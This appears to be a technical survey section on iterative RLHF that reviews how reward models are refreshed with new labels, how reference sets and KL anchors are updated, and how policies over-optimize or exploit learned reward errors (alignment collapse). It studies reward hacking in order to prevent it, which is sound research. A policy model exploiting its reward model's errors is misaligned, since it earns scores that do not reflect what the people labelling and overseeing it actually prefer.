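Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, already used this loop with GPT-2. Their labellers chose the best of four responses while the policy was training. Before the $n$th of $N_\pi$ training episodes, the schedule required

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number at the start and $N$ the number at the end. Training paused if the labellers fell behind. Halfway through, the last factor is $1 - 0.25$, so 75 percent of the additional labels have arrived. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times at evenly spaced label counts, which puts about half of the retrainings in the first 29 percent of the run. This schedule suits a policy that changes fastest at the beginning. It is less suitable if over-optimization sets in late, because only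 a quarter of the new labels come from the second half of training.

Each time Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model, they started from the original language model with a new final layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. On TL;DR summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained this way 71 percent of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on labels for the original model's outputs. On two tasks that rewarded a style of writing, they preferred it 50 and 52 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed very little data. If labels on the original model's outputs are enough to determine the reward, new labels add little.

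In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models were less well calibrated at high scores, where a difference in score predicted less accurately how often people would prefer one response to the other. They attributed this to a lack of high-scoring training data. To address it, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added those comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies, repeating the cycle roughly every week. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

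A controlled experiment varied the source of the comparison data while keeping the quantity fixed. It compared two policies whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model's data came entirely from early models' responses. The second's came in equal parts from early models, from the responses a reward model scored highest among several samples, and from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Newer responses were therefore more valuable than extra old ones, although the experiment doesn't show how much each of the two new sources contributed.

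Collecting fresh responses can help little if labellers answer the wrong question. For harmlessness, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses. Policies trained on this data soon scored near the top of the harmlessness range, often by giving the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy, to any sensitive question. The dataset contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, and asking which response was worse would not have supplied many more. Bai and colleagues planned to ask labellers to pick the best response instead.

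### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues studied in the most detail how to use data from successive rounds. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled which one was preferred. Each round, the researchers trained a new proxy, with 70 or 160 million parameters, from the same starting checkpoint. They then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very small KL coefficient of 0.0001. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

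They compared three ways of choosing the proxy's training data. By the fourth round, one proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 pairs, one from a sample of 1,000 spread equally over all rounds, and one from all 4,000. The policy restarted from the SFT model each time.

Using all the pairs gave the highest gold reward, most clearly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the SFT policy. The sample did slightly better than the latest pairs alone. All three avoided the first round's collapse, in which the gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats.

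The full set of pairs is both larger and more varied than the latest pairs alone. The sample is as varied as the full set but no larger than the latest pairs, and it brought only a slight improvement, so most of the advantage probably came from size. The datasets were also very small. If a proxy needs about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the combined dataset is large enough from the second round on, while the other two never reach that size. A team that collects 30,000 pairs per round might lose much less by discarding old ones.

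Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights did no better than using the latest model alone. By the fourth round, with 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as pooling all the pairs.

For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues note that the loop is not guaranteed to converge quickly. The relevant theorem requires a small change in the reward model to produce only a small change in the policy's responses. With a KL coefficient of 0.0001, however, raising a response's score by 0.001 multiplies its weight in the optimal policy by about 22,000.

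Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was the most robust choice. When training instead continued from the latest policy, a policy that had over-optimized in the second round did not recover, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in its responses. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. The drawback of restarting from the SFT model is that the policy has to relearn earlier improvements and has less opportunity to build on them.

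All of these experiments varied the reward model's training data and none used a distance penalty, so they don't show that measuring distance from the pooled pairs would prevent over-optimization. The researchers did collect more direct evidence by comparing the distributions of proxy and gold scores at intervals during training, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The two distributions became more alike until the policy's responses resembled the proxy's training data, then diverged as the policy moved further away. We would expect this if the proxy is most accurate near its labelled responses. But two sets of scores can have similar distributions and still rank responses differently. For example, if the gold scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, a proxy that reversed every ranking could have exactly the same distribution.

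If old pairs improve the reward model, developers should keep training on them and include them in the reference set. Leaving them out penalizes responses whose scores the labels support well. But if developers train the reward model only on the latest pairs, they should leave old responses out of the set, because those labels didn't influence the current weights.

Keeping the old responses also helps when training restarts from the SFT policy. After the first round, the newest pairs come from a policy that reinforcement learning has already moved away from the SFT model. A restarted policy begins far from those pairs, so a penalty based on them alone could be heaviest at the start of training.

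### Pooling, replacing or separating the data

The earlier two-feature example shows what each choice does to a Mahalanobis distance. The old labelled responses have mean (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in detail and 1 in informality, and response B lies at (0, 4). Suppose the policy becomes more informal, and developers label an equal number of new responses with mean (0, 4) and the same variances. The pooled mean is (0, 2). The variance in detail is still 4, but the variance in informality rises to $1 + 2^2 = 5$, because the pooled variance includes the gap between the two groups' means.

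| Response | From the old set | From the new set | From the pooled set | From the nearer of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.89 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, −4.5) | 4.5 | 8.5 | 2.91 | 4.5 |

The 1 percent cutoff for two dimensions is a distance of about 3.03. At that cutoff, pooling the old and new sets correctly brings (0, 4) inside the boundary. Replacing the old set also does this, but it makes (0, 0) an outlier even though labellers have judged many responses like it.

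Pooling wrongly ranks (0, 2) as the most typical response, even though it lies 2 units from the centre of either group. If the new responses were centred on (0, 8) instead, the midpoint would be 4 units from both centres, and its pooled distance would still be zero. The shift towards informality also widens the boundary in both directions, so pooling wrongly accepts (0, −4.5), which is much more formal than nearly all the labelled responses.

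Developers can avoid both mistakes by keeping a separate mean and covariance for each cluster and using the smallest distance. Collection rounds don't always make good clusters, since one round may contain both poems and legal advice. Developers can also measure the distance to the nearest labelled responses instead. With 60,000 labelled responses and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, an exact search takes about 246 million multiplications per new response, compared with 17 million for a Mahalanobis distance, but this is still far less computation than running a large reward model.

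Whether to penalize the midpoint depends on the shape of the reward. If the reward is linear in the embedding, labels on both sides determine the score in between, and AdvPO's $M$ reflects this. With 1,000 responses in each group, its value along informality rises from 1,000 to 18,000, ignoring $\lambda$. The uncertainty of (0, 4) falls from 0.126 to 0.030, and that of (0, 2) is 0.015. Separate clusters are safer if the reward may not be linear, because people might like both formal and casual answers but dislike an awkward mixture.

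The labels may also fail to connect old responses with new ones. If both responses in every pair come from the same round, the reward model has to infer which group is better from comparisons within each. To measure progress, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two responses from the original model alongside two from the current policy. Those comparisons could also go into the training data, which would link the two groups.

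Comparisons between a policy's response and the original model's work better as a supplement than as the main source of new labels. In one DEPO experiment, the average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original model. The paper suggests that the mixed pairs were often too easy to be informative.

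### When to refresh

Developers can refresh on a fixed schedule. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, with a larger reward model replacing human labellers. One method collected every label on the initial policy's responses. Another switched to a newly trained policy after every 25,600 labels, retraining the policy and its reward model from their starting points on all the data so far. A third updated both after every 64 labels. The two methods that refreshed did much better than the first.

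Shorter intervals help more, according to Asghari and colleagues, but retraining from scratch each time then takes a lot of compute. Updating the existing models takes less, but performance tends to collapse after a while. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

A schedule doesn't adjust to how quickly the policy is changing. An alternative is to refresh when more than, say, 10 percent of the policy's responses lie beyond the reference set's cutoff. This check needs no new labels and can run continuously. But it can trigger a refresh when the reward model is generalizing well, and it can miss reward model errors on responses whose embeddings are close to those in the reference set.

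Measuring accuracy directly is more reliable but requires some labels. In *D2PO* (2024), Singhal, Lambert and colleagues trained reward models on 50,000 comparisons and tracked their accuracy on pairs from the current policy. In most of their synthetic tasks, accuracy declined as the policy changed, at some points to close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The D2PO method prevented this decline by periodically obtaining new labels and updating the reward model. On a more realistic chat task, the updated model was also more accurate than the fixed one early in training, but by a smaller margin.

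A check on 200 randomly chosen pairs has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when accuracy is 70 percent. That is enough to detect a fall to 50 percent but not to 66 percent. The pairs have to be random because a sample of unusually difficult or uncertain pairs would underestimate accuracy. After the check, the labeled pairs can be added to the training data.

Even a real drop in accuracy doesn't always mean the reward model has become worse. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74 percent accurate on pairs from early models, 70 percent on pairs chosen by rejection sampling and 67 percent on pairs from policies trained in earlier rounds. They take this as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with perfect scores would match only 74 percent of labels if the two responses' scores always differed by 1.05 points,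 and 67 percent if they always differed by 0.71.

A better trigger for collecting new labels is the gap between the reward model's actual accuracy and the accuracy its scores predict. If both are 67 percent, the pairs are just close in quality. If the scores predict 80 percent but actual accuracy is 67 percent, the model is overconfident about the policy's current responses and needs new labels.

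### Which responses to label

Penalizing responses far from the reference set makes it harder to learn about them. If the penalty is strong, the policy seldom generates the responses that would extend the set, so new labels mostly duplicate information from the old ones. BSPO can make this gap permanent. If the policy learns never to use an unsupported token, the token won't appear in the next round's pairs, and a refitted β will probably exclude it again.

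Developers can resolve the conflict by keeping the penalty on the policy meant for users and using a less restricted policy to generate responses for labellers. When the reward model overrates a response, having a person check it first uses one label, but if training rewards it, the policy may start producing it across many prompts.

The mathematics behind the penalty can also guide the choice of labels. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies classical methods of experimental design to the reward model's last layer. One such rule, which the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes, chooses the pairs that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. For the matrix $H$, which records what the comparisons reveal about each direction, a new pair with embedding difference $\Delta$ gives

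$$\det\left(H + s\,\Delta\Delta^\top\right) = \det(H)\left(1 + s\,\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta\right)$$

where $s$ is the slope of the logistic function at the difference between the two scores. The best pair differs in a poorly understood direction and has an uncertain outcome. Suppose $H$ is 10,000 along detail and 100 along tone. With equal scores, so that $s = 0.25$, a pair that differs by 2 in detail increases the determinant by 0.01 percent. A pair that differs by only 1 in tone increases it by 0.25 percent. If the reward model already expects a four-point gap between the two responses that differ in tone, the increase drops to about 0.02 percent.

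Distance from the reference set is only a rough guide to which pairs of responses people should label, because two responses can both be far from the set but nearly identical to each other. Having people compare them would reveal almost nothing.

Asghari and colleagues select pairs by a related measure. They sample 16 responses to each prompt, use 100 small reward heads to predict the outcome of every possible comparison, and request a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a question about a text's sentiment, the method chose a pair with the answers "positive" and "neutral" over a pair in which both responses answered "positive" in slightly different words.

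With this selection method and continual updates, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the performance of 200,000 labels on the initial policy's responses. The whole system contributed to this tenfold saving, not just the choice of pairs. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. Neither figure has been confirmed with human labellers, because the same simulated labeller supplied the training labels and judged the results.

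*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random selection in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help in one fragile setting, training Gemma-2B for harmlessness. Under two of the judges, some runs with random selection collapsed, so accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 to 12 points, whereas it hardly changed with active selection.

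Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which favors prompts with varied answers and then pairs with a large difference in implied reward. The determinant formula implies that a reward model should learn relatively little from such pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead recommends labelling pairs with nearly equal rewards. But Singhal and colleagues generally found that choosing the smallest reward differences worked about as well as choosing at random. Some pairs have nearly equal rewards because both responses make the same point, so a small difference in reward is not enough to make a pair informative.

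DEPO adds a bonus to its objective based on a distance like AdvPO's. The distance measures how poorly past comparisons cover the difference between two responses, so the bonus is larger when coverage is poor. After three rounds, DEPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 41.6 percent, compared with 36.1 percent for online DPO. POPO, which has a similar exploration term but no distance bonus, reached 40.1 percent, so most of DEPO's improvement over online DPO doesn't depend on distance.

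The bonus may add so little because it is small. DEPO rescales it so that a typical value is 0.02. In the practical version of the objective, this value is a constant inside a sigmoid, and its only effect on training is to change the sigmoid's slope by at most about 2 percent. Unusually distant pairs get a larger bonus.

The paper's evidence that DEPO broadens coverage is also hard to interpret. The ten most common directions account for 59 percent of the variation in DEPO's comparisons, compared with 69 percent for DPO. Under the paper's definition, the 59 percent figure would limit DEPO's effective dimension to about 6 percent of the 512 available, but the paper reports 81 percent.

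Theoretical papers also disagree about whether an exploration bonus is necessary. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) warns that ordinary sampling may never find an excellent response that the policy gives a low probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that sampling from the current best policy is enough. The strength of the KL penalty may determine which argument matters more in practice. If learned rewards span a range of $R$ and the KL coefficient is $\eta$, the optimal policy gives every response at least $e^{-R/\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. For $R = 1$, this minimum is 14 percent of the reference probability at $\eta = 0.5$, so labellers will still see a response that the reward model wrongly scored low. At $\eta = 0.1$, it is about one part in 22,000, and the mistake could persist for many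 rounds.

Choosing responses to label by uncertainty alone can also select ones that don't matter. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for concentrating on uncertainty that is relevant to improving the policy. Suppose the best known response scores 3. A response with an estimated score of 1, give or take 0.5, is not worth labeling, because even its highest plausible score, 1.5, is well below 3. A response with an estimated score of 2.5, give or take 1, is worth labeling because it could score as high as 3.5.

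Another approach is to obtain judgements during training for the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a stronger language model judges these pairs, and the policy update uses its verdicts directly. The policy can then learn from unfamiliar responses without relying on unsupported scores or incurring a distance penalty. The paper describes adding the verdicts to the reward model's training data as a natural extension but does not do so, so the reward model remains just as uncertain about similar pairs.

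## Refreshing the set without new labels

Recomputing the reference set from current-policy samples alone makes the distance penalty less useful, though developers may favor it because sampling is quick and needs no labellers. The penalty helps because a large distance marks responses for which the reward model lacks evidence. Samples from the current policy show what it writes but not whether people like it, so they add no evidence. Recentering the set on these samples therefore stops the penalty from flagging similar responses, while the reward model's errors on them remain.

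In the earlier two-feature example, the SFT outputs are centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in detail and 4 in informality, and response A, at (4, 0), lies at distance 4 from them. If the reward model overrates detail by 0.3 points per unit, it overrates A by 1.2 points, and a penalty of 0.3 per unit of distance cancels the error. Suppose the policy then learns to write responses like A, and developers recentre the set on its outputs. A's distance falls to 0 and its penalty disappears, but the reward model still overrates A by 1.2 points because nobody has added new labels. If the variances stay the same, an ordinary SFT response at (0, 0) now lies at distance 4 and loses 1.2 points.

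The other two measures have the same weakness. AdvPO's matrix $M$ doesn't depend on the labellers' verdicts, so developers could add unlabelled responses to it by mistake. If $M$ is 100 along some direction, a response 4 units out along it has an uncertainty of 0.4, ignoring the constant $b$. Adding 1,000 unlabelled samples like it raises $M$ to 16,100 and cuts the uncertainty to 0.03. If developers refit β to the policy's own outputs, any token the policy has begun to overuse becomes supported. IBL avoids the problem by computing its SFT cloud once, before training.

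If the reward model happens to be accurate in the new region, recentering does no harm and removes a needless penalty. But developers need some labels to know whether the model is accurate there. Methods that use the current policy to change the reward model itself are a stronger challenge to the argument.

### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi$ would be more likely to write. The weight of a pair is

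$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

and it multiplies the pair's usual loss. If the SFT policy wrote the pairs, the weighted average loss over them equals, in expectation, the loss on pairs from the current policy. The method, OCRM, therefore needs neither new labels nor new samples for this step.

The policy's probabilities show which existing labels matter most for its current outputs, though they don't measure quality. Weighting the labelled pairs accordingly helps when the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose 900 pairs compare plain answers with moderately detailed ones, 100 compare moderately detailed answers with very detailed ones, and labellers always prefer moderate detail. A reward model with a single coefficient for detail can't represent this preference. Trained on all pairs equally,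 it learns a coefficient of +2.2, which favours more detail. If the current policy would produce the two kinds of pair in the opposite proportions, reweighting gives the first kind a weight of 1/9 and the second a weight of 9. The retrained model then learns a coefficient of −2.2, which ranks most of the policy's current pairs correctly.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. In this example, the 1,000 weighted pairs carry about as much information as 120 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the retrained model's excess loss that is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $W$ is the largest possible weight. If $W$ doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many labels. With unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit people's preferences everywhere would gain nothing from reweighting.

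The weights fail when no labelled response lies near the current policy. The method's only formal requirement, that the SFT policy give every response some probability, doesn't rule this out, because any language model meets it. In the earlier example, one response's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.05 while the others keep their proportions. If no labelled pair contains that response, every pair has the same weight, $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, and retraining changes nothing. The only sign of trouble is that the average weight is below 1, and with real text the weights vary too much for this to be a reliable check.

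That variation also leads Ackermann and colleagues to limit the weights and raise them to the power 0.001. Even a pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to write than the SFT policy then keeps about 90 percent of the normal weight. The theorem concerns the unflattened weights, so it doesn't cover the version they used for language models.

SFT policies generated 278,496 pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. After every 100,000 training samples, OCRM retrained the reward model, made the latest policy the new KL reference, and reset the optimizer and the value network (PPO's critic). The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference response.

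| Task and policy | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B (mean of three runs) | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

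OCRM did better in every comparison, by 9 to 28 points after three stages on summaries and by about 3 points on short general instructions. It also did better when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labelling and evaluation, winning 70.4 percent of the time after three stages against 57.0 percent for PPO. Three stages took about 19 percent longer than ordinary PPO.

The ablations make it doubtful that the weights account for most of the gain. In a single run with Pythia 1B, PPO reached a 59.6 percent win rate. Resetting the value network and optimizer brought it to 60.0. Keeping the original reward model but moving the KL reference brought it to 67.5, compared with 68.6 for two full stages of OCRM. That 1.1-point difference is well within the noise: when Ackermann and colleagues varied the flattening power between 0.001 and 0.03, the win rate moved between 70.0 and 74.4 percent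 with no clear pattern. Three full stages reached 71.7 percent, so retraining may have helped more there. However, the ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. A freshly trained model may help even without the weights, because the policy hasn't yet exploited its particular errors.

### Moving the KL reference

Ackermann and colleagues move the KL reference on the grounds that the reweighted reward model is accurate near the latest policy. Without such a correction, moving the reference is another form of recentering. Its effect is easy to calculate if each round reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the SFT policy's probabilities by $e^{r_1/\eta}$, the second multiplies the result by $e^{r_2/\eta}$, and so on. After $m$ rounds,

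$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_m(x,y)}{\eta}\right)$$

If the reward model never changes, $m$ rounds at coefficient $\eta$ give the same policy as one round at $\eta/m$. For example, three rounds at 0.05 are equivalent to one at about 0.017. Moving the reference then only weakens the penalty, which helps if the penalty was too strong. It apparently was in the OCRM experiments, where PPO scored better at 0.03 than at the standard 0.05. But no fixed coefficient that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched OCRM, so a weaker penalty alone may not explain the whole gain. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so the equivalence is approximate.

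Old errors also persist when the reward model changes, because $r_1$ remains in the formula's sum. Suppose the first reward model scores a response one point too high and the second scores it correctly. With $\eta = 0.1$, the response still has 22,000 times its proper weight after the second round. Restarting from the SFT policy with the original reference removes $r_1$, which may be one reason restarting was the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

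A separate KL budget for each round doesn't limit the total drift from the SFT policy in any simple way. Suppose the policy's latent vectors are normally distributed with a fixed covariance, and each of four rounds uses a budget of 8 nats to shift the mean by 4 units. If the shifts are at right angles, the total divergence is 32 nats, the sum of the four budgets. If they all point the same way, as they would when the policy keeps exploiting the same error, the mean moves 16 units and the total divergence is 128 nats.

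Without the normal assumption, the total can be even larger. For example, a particular 200-token response might have a probability of $e^{-200}$ under the SFT policy, which is ordinary for a text of that length. Raising its probability to 0.04 in the first round moves the policy about 7.8 nats from the SFT policy. If the second round then makes the policy write this response every time, the policy moves only 3.2 nats from the new reference but ends up 200 nats from the SFT policy.

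Developers can prevent this by measuring the total divergence, or by keeping a second, weaker penalty on divergence from the SFT policy. If that penalty has coefficient $\eta_0$ and the reward stays the same, repeated rounds converge to the policy that $\eta_0$ alone would give, however often developers update the other reference.

Some methods update the reference during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) describes two ways to do this: copying the current policy into the reference at intervals, or shifting the reference's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy after each step. With a fraction of 0.01, the reference lags about 100 steps behind a steadily moving policy. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it moves overall. WARP (2024) uses a running average of the policy's weights as its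 KL reference. In each round, it merges several separately trained policies and moves the result part of the way back towards the round's starting weights. This reduces the change in each round, but the changes can still accumulate over many rounds.

ProRL (2025), a method for long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning tasks, periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues describe these resets as identical to their ablation that moves only the KL reference. However, ProRL's success doesn't show that resets are safe with a learned reward, because its rewards come from programs that check answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding. These programs apply the same rule however far the policy has moved from its starting point. In this setting, resets can relax a KL penalty that was holding the policy back, without the risk that a learned reward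 model becomes less accurate.

### Matching features and inferring labels

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, can also adapt a reward model to the current policy. A small network learns to tell labelled from unlabelled responses by their embeddings, while the reward model learns to produce embeddings that the network can't tell apart and still fit the labelled pairs. In the example above, training might move the response at (4, 0) to the centre of the labelled cloud. Its distance would fall to zero, as in recentering, but its reward would also change, because it would get the score of the labelled responses around it.

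The new score's accuracy depends on good new responses ending up beside good old ones, which the samples can't test. Wu and Choudhury give an example where this fails, in which the task is to pick the odd item out of a list. The labelled lists contain fruits and one vegetable, and the new lists contain vegetables and one fruit. The reward model can make the two kinds of list look alike and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is wrong for every new list.

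Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the proportions of different kinds of responses, which causes another problem. If half of the labelled responses are refusals but only 10 percent of the policy's new responses are, a perfect match between the two sets of embeddings requires half of the new responses to look like refusals. At least 40 percent of the new responses would then be helpful answers with the embeddings of refusals.

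Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse, including some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and adapted the reward model to those responses. Across three runs, the policy improved faster than under a fixed reward model and chose correctly between answering and refusing more often. The "true" reward measured only that choice, so the test shows that matching embeddings can preserve a simple distinction but provides little evidence about answers that differ in accuracy or quality.

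Two earlier methods also tried to use unlabelled samples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) sampled ten responses per prompt from a trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group contained at least half of the responses, they took a preferred response from it and a rejected one from outside it. They added these pairs to the human-labelled ones, retrained the reward model and then trained a new policy from the SFT model. On AlpacaFarm, the new policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 50.2 percent, and PPO's was 46.8 percent. With human labels and human judges, the rates were 57.4 and 55.1 percent.

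The added labels were correct only 59 percent of the time, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator. If the errors were random, 10,000 such labels on closely matched responses would carry about as much information as 320 correct ones. The errors are probably not random, because the method assumes that the policy's most common answer is the best. If the policy has learned to agree with a user's mistaken claim nine times out of ten, the new labels will favour agreement. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. In one of these, summarisation with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it scored 72.8 percent and PPO scored 80.5 percent.

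MetaRM (2024) adjusts training on the old pairs so that the reward model also spreads out its scores for the new policy's responses, without inferring labels for them. This can help if the model ranks those responses correctly but scores them almost equally. The wider spread also makes errors more influential when the ranking is wrong.

### When the policy shapes its reward model's data

Even true labels may not be enough if the policy determines which responses get them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat repeated RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then fits itself to labels on the policy's responses. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. A policy that took the later retraining into account would instead maximize

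$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \bar g^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x,y)$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the reward model's loss on the response, $H$ is the curvature of its total loss, and $\bar g$ measures how the policy's average reward depends on the reward model's parameters. Gauthier and colleagues call the subtracted product parameter steering. It measures how labelling more responses of this kind would change the average reward.

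A simple case shows why the extra term can help. Suppose the labels are numerical ratings, and the reward model minimizes squared error and includes a freely adjustable constant. After full retraining, the model's average score on the policy's responses equals the average true value of those responses. An ordinary policy gains from overrated responses until the next retraining, but a policy that anticipated the retraining could gain nothing from them. With pairwise labels the constant cancels out, so the two averages no longer match exactly.

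Computing $H^{-1}$ for a large network is impractical, so Gauthier and colleagues use a simpler correction, $-(r - u)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$, where $u$ is the response's true value and $\nabla r$ is the gradient of its score with respect to the parameters. It lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. For a linear reward, keeping $H^{-1}$ would replace $\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$ with $h^\top H^{-1} h$, the square of an uncertainty like AdvPO's. The distance therefore determines how strongly a label would change the score, but finding the direction of the change requires the label itself.

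Gauthier and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions and the true value peaks at one location. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model received five new points with their exact true values and trained on the latest 50. The ordinary policy improved at first, then drifted away from the peak, a failure they call alignment collapse. With the correction, the policy reached the peak.

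In the simulation, the labels are exact and training on an overrated point lowers its score, which doesn't fit the abstract's claim that feedback on exploited responses reinforces the reward model's errors. The appendix gives a more convincing informal explanation, that by the time the reward model corrects one error, the policy has moved on to another region. The ablations fit this explanation. Enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping all past data. Keeping only the latest 500 points did not reliably help. Like Wolf and colleagues' experiments, these results support keeping old labelled data.

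The language-model experiment is harder to interpret. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight responses to each of 500 prompts and trained on the one with the highest score, while the reward model's last layer learned from new preference labels. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The policy trained with the correction won 63 percent of the decided comparisons against the policy trained without it. However, the correction in this experiment used the true preferences to choose among the eight responses, which ordinary training could not do.

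The "true" preferences also came from a frozen copy of the starting model, which scored a response by how probable its tokens were. Responses typical of the starting policy therefore counted as better, and the correction favoured responses close to that policy. A KL penalty or a penalty on distance from the SFT outputs might have had a similar effect. A control that added the starting model's average log-probability per token to the selection score would help show whether the correction did more than favour typical responses.

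A more practical version estimates each error from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. If new labels have just lowered the score of a kind of response relative to the alternative, the reward model was probably overrating it. The estimated error had the right sign for 93 percent of the candidate responses. The resulting policy won 242 comparisons against an ordinarily trained policy, lost 201 and tied 374. A lead that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the result comes from a single training run. The estimate also depends on new labels, because without them a reward model that has converged on its old pairs would stop changing, and the correction would be zero however far the policy had moved.
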